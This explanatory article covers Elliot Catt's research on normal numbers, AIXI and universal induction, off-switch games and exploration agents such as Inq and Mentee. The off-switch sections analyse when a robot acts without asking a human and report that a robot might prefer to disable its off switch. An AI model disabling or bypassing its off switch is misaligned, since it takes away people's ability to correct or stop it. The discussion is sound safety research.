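# Elliot Catt: from Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University to Google DeepMind

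## Catt's education and career, and the theory of universal agents

Elliot Catt is a mathematician and computer scientist who works on universal artificial intelligence (UAI), a mathematical theory of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. Marcus Hutter first set out the theory in 2000. Catt earned his doctorate in it at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where Hutter was one of his supervisors, and in 2024 he was a Research Scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in London. He wrote a textbook on the theory, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with Hutter and David Quarel.

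### Normal numbers at Newcastle

Catt started in number theory. On 3 February 2015 he gave a talk on normal numbers at CARMA, a centre for computer-assisted mathematics at the University of Newcastle in Australia. A number is normal in base b if every block of k digits appears in its base-b expansion with long-run frequency 1/b^k. In base ten, for example, each digit appears a tenth of the time and each pair of digits a hundredth of the time. Émile Borel showed in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal, but the first explicit example came only in 1933, when D. G. Champernowne gave 0.123456789101112…, formed by writing the positive integers one after another.

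Champernowne's number is normal but clearly not random, which suggests that normality is a rather weak test. Adrian Belshaw and Peter Borwein proposed a stricter one, strong normality, which also covers how far the digit counts stray from their average. According to probability theory, the number of 7s among the first n digits of a random decimal sequence repeatedly strays from n/10 in both directions by about 0.3 × √(2n log log n), and in the long run by not appreciably more. In a strongly normal number, the counts of single digits and of longer blocks must stray as far as they would in a random sequence.

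Catt's slides for the talk, *Investigations into Normal numbers and Experimental Mathematics* (2015), plot this wandering for up to 100 million digits. Some of the numbers were built like Champernowne's but from the values of a polynomial, such as the squares or the cubes, and others were famous constants, including π and e. The constants mostly stayed inside the band of ±0.3, and Catt conjectured that their single digits pass the strong test in base ten and that the polynomial numbers fail it. The plots are fairly weak evidence for the first conjecture, since log log n is only about 2.9 at the hundred-millionth digit. Catt also listed proving that π + e is irrational as future work, with the note "Probably above my calibre at this point".

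Catt, Coons and Velich soon proved a related result in *Strong Normality and Generalized Copeland–Erdős Numbers* (2016). They showed that removing a sufficiently sparse set of integers from Champernowne's list and writing out the rest never produces a strongly normal number. Their main example is 0.46891012…, made from the composite integers. Arthur Copeland and Paul Erdős proved in 1946 that this number is normal in base ten, and the new theorem shows that it is not strongly normal.

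The argument counts the 1s at points where they are overrepresented. The integers from 1 to 199 contain 489 digits, of which about 49 would be 1s if all digits were equally common. There are 140, because the last hundred numbers all begin with 1. The excess is 91, and the strong test would allow about 13. The same happens at 1,999 and 19,999, and the excess grows much faster than the allowance. Removing the primes removes some of those 1s. For integers of k digits, with k very large, the excess is about 0.091 × 10^k, and removing the primes can reduce it by at most about 0.087 × 10^k, even if every digit of every prime were a 1. The theorem therefore only just covers the primes, and Catt and colleagues acknowledged that the method fails for any substantially denser set. They had no proof for the number made from the primes themselves. Catt's conjecture about polynomial numbers appears in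 the paper as an open question.

Michael Coons was a mathematician at Newcastle. Catt and Jordan Velich held undergraduate summer research scholarships from CARMA. The paper appeared in the journal *Integers* on 29 February 2016, without a statement of who did which part.

### From Canberra to London

The next entry in Catt's dblp bibliography is a 2017 conference paper on the off-switch game, a model in which a robot may act, switch itself off or let a human decide. His coauthors included Hutter, then a full-time professor at ANU, and Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher.

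Catt did doctoral research at ANU's School of Computing from July 2018 to April 2022. The title page of Catt's thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists Hutter and Joel Veness as supervisors, and Catt's declaration also credits Laurent Orseau with guiding the work. VideoLectures' *Joel Veness* describes Veness, as a research student at the University of New South Wales, looking for ways to scale down Hutter's ideal agent to something a computer could run. Two of the thesis chapters come from papers with Michael K. Cohen about agents that explore. Another comes from a paper with Michael Norrish, in which they used a computer to check proofs about Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of simplicity that underlies the theory. Catt also worked on the textbook with Quarel, who was completing a PhD at ANU when it appeared.

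*HomePage of Marcus Hutter* dates Hutter's move to DeepMind in London to 2019, about a year after Catt began his doctorate. Hutter kept an honorary professorship at ANU, but he writes in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he can no longer hire there and takes on new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances. So for most of Catt's time as a student, one of his supervisors worked at the laboratory where Catt later took a post, though the overlap is not evidence that Hutter's move led to Catt's.

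The publisher's biography for the 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues lists Catt as a Research Scientist at DeepMind London. It also lists a BSc and an MSc in mathematics, a PhD in computer science, and experience lecturing on Advanced Artificial Intelligence at ANU. It doesn't give a university or year for the two mathematics degrees, though Newcastle is a reasonable guess for the BSc because of the Newcastle scholarship.

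The biography also doesn't give a starting date at DeepMind, and the date can't be inferred from the papers. Hutter was there from 2019 and kept publishing with his student, so a DeepMind co-author on a paper from those years is weak evidence of where Catt worked. ML Anthology's entry for *Catt, Elliot* lists one machine-learning conference paper from 2019 and six from 2023 and 2024, the last of them a study of chess-playing neural networks.

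### An agent in an unknown environment

In UAI, an agent takes an action at each step, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The actions are legal moves for a chess program, or steering, accelerating and braking for a program that drives a car. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from the history. The value of a policy in a given environment is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted so that the sum stays finite.

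Hutter's agent does not know its environment and may assume only that some computer program could simulate it, including any chance events. If the agent knew the environment, finding the best policy would be only a planning problem, though perhaps a very large one. Instead, it has to predict the results of its actions while it is still learning what the environment is like, and most of the theory is about how to make those predictions.

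Without actions, the problem is to predict what comes next in a sequence, such as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. The next digit is 2 if these are the digits of π, 3 if the six digits repeat forever, and could be any digit if someone typed the six at random. All three explanations are logically possible. People usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and using that preference in mathematics requires a measure of simplicity.

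Kolmogorov complexity is that measure. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them. So do the first million digits of Champernowne's number, which is normal in base ten but can be printed by a program that simply counts. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have a complexity of about 3.3 million bits, since no program much shorter than a list of the digits can produce them. Replacing U with another universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, namely the length of a program that lets us simulate one machine on the other. This constant is negligible for long strings, but it can largely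 determine the complexity of a six-digit string.

K is also incomputable, meaning that no program can compute it. Suppose one could. Then a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, but it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. In practice, one can always find a program that prints a given string, but to be certain that it is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and might yet print the string.

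### Solomonoff induction and the Bayesian mixture

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, does not bet everything on the shortest program. It keeps every program that fits the data and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The prior probability of a sequence beginning with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

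One can think of M(x) as the probability that U's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its program. The predicted probability that y comes right after x is then M(xy)/M(x).

This method is less confident than a person would be about how 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 continues. A program that stores the six digits needs about 20 bits plus some overhead, and a program that computes π may well be longer than that. But each further digit adds about 3.3 bits to the stored list, which divides its weight by ten, while the π program stays the same length. After a hundred digits the list takes 332 bits. If the π program takes 150 bits (an invented but not absurd figure), it outweighs the list by a factor of about 2^182, and for practical purposes the prediction is the next digit of π.

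Solomonoff's prior can also be written, up to a constant factor, as a Bayesian mixture, a form that carries over better to agents. A Bayesian mixture is a weighted average of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to what will happen. As data arrive, each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a coin is either fair (weight 3/4) or always lands heads (weight 1/4). After three heads in a row, the weight of the second hypothesis rises to about 0.73. The mixture for Solomonoff's prior contains every computable hypothesis, and a hypothesis of complexity K starts with weight 2^(−K).

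If the true source of the data is in the mixture, the mixture's expected squared errors, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most K × ln 2, where K is the complexity of that source. Because the total is finite, the expected errors must approach zero, and the bound is lower for simpler sources.

### AIXI

AIXI is what results when the actions go back in. Take every computable environment ν, weight it by 2^(−K(ν)), and call the mixture ξ:

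ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions), summed over all ν,

where a percept is an observation together with its reward. AIXI is the agent whose policy has the highest value in ξ. To choose an action it considers each one open to it, then each percept that might follow, then the best action in reply to that, and so on to the end of its planning horizon, and it averages the rewards along the way using the probabilities in ξ. Environments that predicted the history badly have little weight left by then and hardly affect the choice.

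*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents the theory as providing a formal measure of intelligence that does not use humans as its standard. The measure scores an agent by its average value across all computable environments, with the same weights 2^(−K), so AIXI scores highest by construction. This qualifies Catt's description of AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, which he himself hedges with "in a sense".

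Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does better in some environment without doing worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) follows that result with the remark that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by such an agent. Google's driving system starts out knowing a good deal about roads, while AIXI would have to learn about them by driving. Catt lists Pareto optimality among the criteria that are too weak to be useful, which seems right, since an agent can satisfy it and still do badly in the one environment people care about.

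AIXI also cannot run on any computer. Its weights depend on K, which no program can compute. Its mixture has infinitely many members. Some candidate programs never return a percept, and there is no general way to tell them from slow ones. Even without these obstacles, planning would be infeasible, because with ten actions and ten possible percepts per step, a plan twenty steps deep has 10^40 branches.

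Catt nevertheless defended UAI in his thesis as a "viable and realistic approach" to artificial general intelligence, arguing that steadily better approximations of AIXI will eventually give something practical. This is a forecast that no theorem about AIXI proves or refutes. The approximations that Hutter and colleagues teach in the textbook replace the universal mixture with context tree weighting, a fast method for averaging over predictors that look back only a limited number of steps. They also replace the exhaustive plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. An agent built this way runs on an ordinary computer, but its mixture no longer contains every computable environment, so the guarantees that depended on including them all no longer apply.

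## Research at ANU on the off switch and safe exploration

Catt's 2017 paper on the off-switch game is about when a household robot should leave a decision to a person. Unlike AIXI, which receives a reward at every step, such a robot would have to work out what people want, and could easily get it wrong. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of independently organised workshops sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Tobias Wängberg and Mikael Böörs, the first two authors, were at Linköping University in Sweden, and Catt, Everitt and Hutter were at ANU. The paper doesn't list individual contributions.

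### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set up the original problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act straight away (disabling its off switch counts as acting), switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot wants whatever is best for the human.

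If the human knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. The human allows good actions and stops bad ones, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its action gains a little by waiting. Waiting helps only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning shut the robot down with some fixed probability, waiting would yield either U or 0 at random, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

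People also make mistakes, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled with a soft-max rule. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 10, the human wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth −50 less than 1% of the time. The researchers also assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the robot sometimes does better not to ask. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

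In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered both assumptions unrealistic. The soft-max rule does seem optimistic, since it makes errors rare whenever the stakes are high. In millisecond share trading, for example, a person can't keep up however much money is involved. Wängberg and colleagues also objected that game theory assumes rational players, which rules out a human who makes mistakes.

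Their solution relies on the human having only two options, so a wrong choice is always the worse one. A rational player would make the same choice if their utility function were −u instead of u. So they replaced a human who is right 90% of the time with a rational player whose utility function is u with probability 0.9 and −u with probability 0.1. The utility function and the value of the action are both chosen at random before the robot moves, and the robot sees neither.

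Five numbers then fix the robot's choice. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if it is good, and L the average loss if it is bad. Let r+ be the probability that the human judges correctly when the action is good, and r− the same probability when it is bad. The expected values are:

- switching off: 0
- acting: pg − (1 − p)L
- asking: p(r+)g − (1 − p)(1 − r−)L

In the last line, the first term comes from good actions that the human allows and the second from bad actions that the human allows by mistake. (The theorem as printed has r− where this line has 1 − r−, but its proof has the right term.) Subtracting one line from another, the robot prefers acting to asking when

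p(1 − r+)g > (1 − p)(r−)L.

The left side is the expected loss from the human vetoing a good action, and the right side is the expected benefit from vetoing a bad one.

Suppose p = 0.6, g = 10, L = 20, and the human is right 90% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Acting gives 6 − 8 = −2 and asking gives 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6, so the robot asks. Now suppose p = 0.95, g = L = 10, and the human is right 80% of the time. Acting gives 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 and asking gives 7.6 − 0.1 = 7.5, so the robot acts without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the human is equally reliable for good and bad actions, the robot prefers asking only if the human is more likely to be right than the action is to be good. In the second example, the human would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

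The formula for asking needs one more condition, which Wängberg and colleagues don't state. Among good actions, the human's chance of error must not depend on how good the action is, and the same must hold for how bad it is among bad ones. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19, equally often, and the human is wrong half the time about the small ones and never about the large ones. Then g = 10 and r+ = 0.75, so the formula gives a good action an average value of 7.5. The correct average is 9.75, because the human errs only on the actions worth 1. A soft-max human also errs more often when less is at stake, so the five numbers don't quite cover the original model, although the paper presents them as enough for any pattern of human error.

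### When the human knows less than the robot

Both models assume that the human knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI assistant may do best to act without asking even when the human is perfectly rational. In their main example, the assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

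| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75, the highest the two can achieve.

The 2017 formula also applies to this example. When the assistant always asks, the human has r+ = r− = 0 for legacy code, because the human refuses it on the version where it works and allows it on the version where it doesn't. For modern code, both numbers are 1. The formula still gives the right choice for each kind of code, but r+ and r− no longer measure rationality, since a perfectly rational person can score zero through ignorance alone.

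Giving the human more information doesn't reliably help either. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues compared a human who knows only the first digit of the version number with one who knows all of it. The better-informed human raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asks about only one type of code instead of both, so the human can infer the type from the request. The human's reliability therefore depends partly on when the assistant chooses to ask. The 2017 model can't represent this because it fixes r+ and r− in advance.

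Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, called the 2017 model more rigorous than the original but artificial, because it treats a mistaken human as someone who minimises utility. This seems harmless with two options, since there is only one way to be wrong, but it would matter with three, because a mistaken person might well pick the second best. Their stronger objection is that the robot never learns anything about the human's preferences. In their own version, the human first sends some examples, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, and the robot estimates the human's utility from these before deciding whether to defer. They again found that the robot must be uncertain about that utility to leave its off switch alone.

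*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a similar game and adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the human's message. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates that deference requires the robot's uncertainty to be well calibrated and the human to be sufficiently rational. The second case above shows why calibration matters. If the real chance that the action is good were 0.6 instead of 0.95, asking would be worth 4 and acting only 2, but the overconfident robot would still act. *The Veto Variable* also notes that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide.

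### Inq and strong asymptotic optimality

The off-switch game ends after one decision. An agent that keeps acting also has to learn what its actions do. Catt worked on this problem with Hutter and Michael K. Cohen, who was at ANU and later at Oxford.

AIXI can stop exploring too early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a simplified AIXI that has two actions, which we can picture as buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either never gives a reward or gives 1 from some unknown step onward, and the agent starts by assigning each possibility a probability of 1/2. Suppose it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. It then assigns a probability of 1/103 to the button ever giving a reward. To try again, it would have to give up an immediate reward of 0.5, and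 with rewards discounted by 10% per step, the tiny chance of a gain doesn't make up for that. So the agent presses the first button forever, even if the second starts giving rewards at step 150.

A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't get stuck in this way. By definition, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. (Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time shrink to zero.) Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can meet the strong requirement. A randomised policy has more flexibility because it can explore with probability 1/t at step t, so exploration becomes ever rarer but never ends.

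*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the first agent to achieve strong asymptotic optimality, called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Much like AIXI, Inq starts with a Bayesian mixture over all computable environments. It usually takes the action that looks best under that mixture, but sometimes explores instead, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

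Information gain measures learning as the distance (technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. For the coin from the Bayesian mixture example (probably fair, but perhaps always heads), the first toss has an expected information gain of about 0.2 bits. After ten heads in a row, the expected gain from the next toss is about 0.013 bits, because the agent is by then nearly sure that the coin always lands heads.

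Some facts take many steps to discover, so Inq considers expeditions of every length m, each the plan that maximises expected information gain over m steps. At each step, the probability of following a given m-step expedition is a constant times its expected gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). The cap is there only to keep the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. To complete an expedition, Inq must choose it again at every step. For a ten-step expedition the cap is 1/1,100 per step, so the chance of completing it through ten such choices is at most about 4 × 10^(−31). That is enough for a theorem about infinite time but wouldn't be much use in practice.

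The proof depends on Inq having a finite amount to learn, so Cohen and colleagues chose prior weights that make its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, finite. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a fixed level infinitely often, Inq would complete that expedition infinitely often and gain infinite information, which is impossible. The probability of exploring therefore falls toward zero, which can happen only if no expedition would give Inq much more information. By then Inq can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, which lets it choose nearly the best one.

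"Any fixed number of steps" is enough because the theorem assumes a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent doesn't become increasingly farsighted. A constant discount rate satisfies this assumption. Cohen and colleagues suspected, but hadn't proved, that the result fails without it. Inq is also incomputable, as any agent with this property must be.

The experiments therefore used an approximation with a much smaller set of possible environments. The agents moved around square grids with one dispenser, which paid a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever an agent was in its cell. They planned six steps ahead, and the results are averages over 50 simulations. The experiments compared Inq with two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. BayesExp explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to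 its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. On the 10×10 grid, all three did about equally well. On the 20×20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling wanders at random when the environment it picks has a dispenser more than six steps away.

This shows that exploring for information can work on a small problem. It doesn't show any practical benefit from the stronger guarantee, since BayesExp did as well without it. Catt says the experiments were his major contribution to the paper and leaves the proofs out of his thesis for that reason, so his coauthors probably did most of the work on the theorem.

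### Why trying everything is dangerous

The grids had no traps, and strong asymptotic optimality guarantees little for an agent that falls into one. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets zero reward forever meets the definition, because no later action could earn it more. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019. A year later they went further and argued that an agent that meets the definition will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

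They first show that such an agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose it jumps off a cliff only finitely many times, say five. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth jump, which brings maximal reward forever. This environment is also computable, and nothing the agent has seen rules it out. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must do well there too, so it can't keep refusing the sixth jump. The same reasoning applies to every later jump, and to any computable plan in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

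If each jump has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving is at most 37% over 1,000 jumps and 1 in 22,000 over 10,000. Over infinite time, it survives only if, from some point on, no recognisable situation gives it even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call this condition incapacitation.

The theorem assumes that the real environment isn't a "heaven" in which the agent's expected reward approaches the maximum, because an agent in heaven could safely stop exploring. This assumption matters less because Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even in heaven. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, for which destruction either happens or stops being regularly available.

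"Incapacitated" is the more debatable half of the conclusion. Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program can't destroy itself and is no worse for lacking that ability. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world is different, since a person with no means of self-harm has lost access to many ordinary things, such as pens. That seems right for an agent that can act freely, but it is an argument about our world and not part of the theorem. The theorem also gives no timescale, so the danger could be very distant for an agent that explores as rarely as Inq. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to treat asymptotic optimality as a design goal, and it makes AIXI's early end to exploration look fairly sensible.

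### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proposed a more modest agent, Mentee, which never explores on its own. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a mentor, who could be a human. It is more likely to do this the more it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy together. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best under its Bayesian mixture.

Mentee has two guarantees, which again assume a bounded horizon and also that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers. Its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit its expected future reward is at least what the mentor would get from the same position. The proof resembles the one for Inq. Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, so it eventually predicts correctly what would happen if the mentor took over, and it would start acting like the mentor if that looked better. The mentor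 has to be safe but needn't be especially good at the task.

In the experiment, Catt and colleagues added traps to the 10×10 grid. An agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than the mentor while deferring to it on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Mentee also outperformed Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps.

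Mentee beat its mentor, which shows that it did more than imitate. Its wins over the other agents are less informative, because those agents had no access to someone who knew where the traps were. A fairer test of Mentee's rule for when to ask would have compared Mentee with an agent that asks the same mentor at random. Catt lists the experimental section as his major contribution, as he does for Inq.

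Mentee isn't safe overall, because it can still walk into a trap on a step where it doesn't ask for help. Its guarantee would still hold in that case, since it compares Mentee with what the mentor could do from inside the trap. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) fixed this problem under different assumptions. In their analysis, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so the agent's total includes the losses from any crash. They proved that the average gap per step still goes to zero and that the agent asks for help ever more rarely. An earlier paper in this line, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), had covered only how to avoid irreparable errors.

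In return, Plaut and colleagues have to assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, which Mentee's theorems don't require. Their guarantee also weakens quickly as states take more numbers to describe. With n numbers per state, the bound on the total gap after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10, the bound on the average gap falls by only about half over a million steps.

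## The doctoral thesis and the textbook

Inq and Mentee take up two of the nine chapters in Catt's thesis. The other research chapters deal with the foundations of UAI, and Catt uses them all to support his claim that UAI is a viable and realistic approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human intelligence in a wide range of environments.

Catt forecasts that approximations of AIXI will eventually become practical, and he expects theorems about AIXI and its relatives to guide people toward them. The thesis chapter he adapted from the joint textbook gives chess as a precedent. A program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly. No computer can do that, but the idea led to programs that search part of the way and play very well.

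Chess is a rather favorable precedent, because a chess program is given the rules, while AIXI has to learn them. Approximations of AIXI gain speed mainly by ignoring most possibilities. By Catt's account, the best direct approximation in 2022 was still the one based on context tree weighting, and he lists overcoming its limited memory as an open problem. His conclusion that UAI is realistic "through efficient algorithms" was therefore optimistic for 2022.

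Catt had already looked for faster approximations on quantum computers. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses the speed prior, an approximation of Solomonoff's prior that penalises slow programs as well as long ones. One of its algorithms gives a quadratic speed-up, which would reduce a trillion steps to roughly a million. A second gives an exponential speed-up but a cruder approximation. Catt and Hutter thought it unlikely that any quantum algorithm could compute the speed prior itself exponentially faster, because the task is closely related to very hard counting problems. The main practical limit is that the probabilities are often tiny. If the true value is one in a trillion, an estimate with an error of one in a million is useless, and reducing the error takes many more trials.

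### Can an agent outside the world be a guide?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents like AIXI as "dualistic". They exist outside their environment, exchange only actions and percepts with it, and have to be larger than it is. A real robot is a small part of the world it has to model. It has limited time to compute, and its computer can be destroyed. We might learn little about such a machine from theorems about an agent with unlimited computation and no body.

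Some of the theorems are also weaker than they look. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of universal computer can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including one that always repeats the same action. The adapted textbook chapter reports this work, but it also states that AIXI eventually does as well as the best agent for any environment it considers. This is true only for more restricted classes of environments. The same chapter cites a 2010 proof by Laurent Orseau that contradicts the general claim, and the agent with two buttons, which gives up on the second one too early, is a simple counterexample.

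The dualism may be easier to fix. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a variant called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to its own actions as well as its percepts. They tested it in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward always copies the last action (0 or 1). For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliably correct, but an adversary has to pick those sequences, and the agent might never produce one itself. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 makes the predictions converge in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments with chance events is an open problem.

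Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. This lets the agent reason about agents as powerful as itself. A program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, but no one has shown the same for AIXI. Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions, works in a similar way. Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest by treating the agent as a collection of bits inside the machine that computes the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

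The post *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* adds that the standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either, and that people got by as dualists for thousands of years. This is a fair reply to the complaint about dualism. It doesn't help much with the complaint about unlimited computation, since people and language models have always had to manage with limited time. Wyeth and Hutter call the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation of reflective AIXI as well. So the theory has promising answers on dualism, but Catt's hope that theorems will guide practical work depends at least as much on solving the computation problem.

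### Checking Kolmogorov complexity by computer

AIXI's weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so mistakes in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity would carry over to AIXI. In 2021 Catt and Michael Norrish published what they believed was the first computer-checked treatment of that theory. They used HOL4, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They proved that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, that switching universal computers changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, and that several standard inequalities hold.

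They also proved the Kraft inequality, which concerns codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If the codewords have lengths n₁, n₂ and so on, then

2^(−n₁) + 2^(−n₂) + … ≤ 1.

Each codeword corresponds to the part of the interval from 0 to 1 containing all the binary fractions that begin with it, and these parts can't overlap. Conversely, a suitable code exists for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality. Catt and Norrish's example gives four bits to each of the 5 vowels and five bits to each of the 21 consonants. The sum is 5/16 + 21/32 = 31/32, which is just under 1, so such a code exists. For UAI, the inequality ensures that the weights 2^(−K) add up to no more than 1, as a prior requires.

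Textbook proofs in this area tend to describe programs in words, such as "take the shortest program for y and turn its output into x". In HOL4, one has to write the program and prove that it works as described. Catt and Norrish wrote theirs partly in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made entirely of functions, because the Turing machines used in textbooks are awkward to program.

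A program with two inputs receives them as a single string of bits, so the machine needs a way to detect where the first input ends. They solved this by writing a 1 for every bit of the first input, then a 0, then the two inputs. For example, the pair 101 and 01 becomes 111010101. The machine counts three 1s, skips the 0, reads the next three bits as the first input and treats the rest as the second.

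This encoding is simple but wasteful. Their bound on the complexity of a pair is

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x) + 2 × length(x) + a constant,

where K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Sharper versions of the theorem need only a logarithmic extra term. With 2 × length(x) bits to spare, one could simply write x out in full and leave out K(x) altogether. Catt and Norrish left the stronger results for later.

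The development has 5,814 lines. The Kraft inequality and its converse take up 2,031 of them, and the complexity inequalities take up 1,751. Another 1,250 prove background facts about strings and numbers that would go unproved in a textbook. The incomputability proof takes up only 528, and about a third of those show that the length of a number in binary behaves like a logarithm. The development does not verify anything about AIXI. In 2022 Catt named Solomonoff induction as the next step, with AIXI after that.

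### Every action as a string of bits

With Hutter, Veness and others, Catt found a way to give agents as different as a chess program and a driving program the same two actions, 0 and 1. The agent produces bits, and a decoder turns them into text using a model that predicts which actions are likely. Once the text contains a complete action, the decoder sends it to the environment. The decoder uses arithmetic coding, a data compression method that encodes text of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits.

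Catt illustrates this with a language model trained on nine megabytes of grandmaster chess games. His example game starts with the Ruy Lopez (e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 Bb5), and it is Black's turn.

| Decoded moves | Length of code |
|---|---|
| a6 | 2 bits (10) |
| a6 Ba4 | 5 bits (10010) |
| a6 Ba4 Nf6 O-O | 10 bits (1001010111) |
| Nh6 | 15 bits (010010101010011) |
| Nh6 Kf1 Qg5 Na3 | 47 bits |

The first three rows follow a standard line. In the last row, White gives up the right to castle, Black puts the queen where a knight can take it, and White doesn't take it. Black has 30 legal moves in the starting position, so numbering them would take five bits each. The model's code is three bits shorter than that for a6 and ten bits longer for Nh6.

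An agent that picks its bits at random will therefore start with 10, and play a6, about a quarter of the time. In general, random bits produce each action with roughly the probability the model assigns it, which gives a learning agent a much better start than random legal moves would. The disadvantage is that a good move that grandmasters rarely play gets a long code, and a move the model gives zero probability gets no code.

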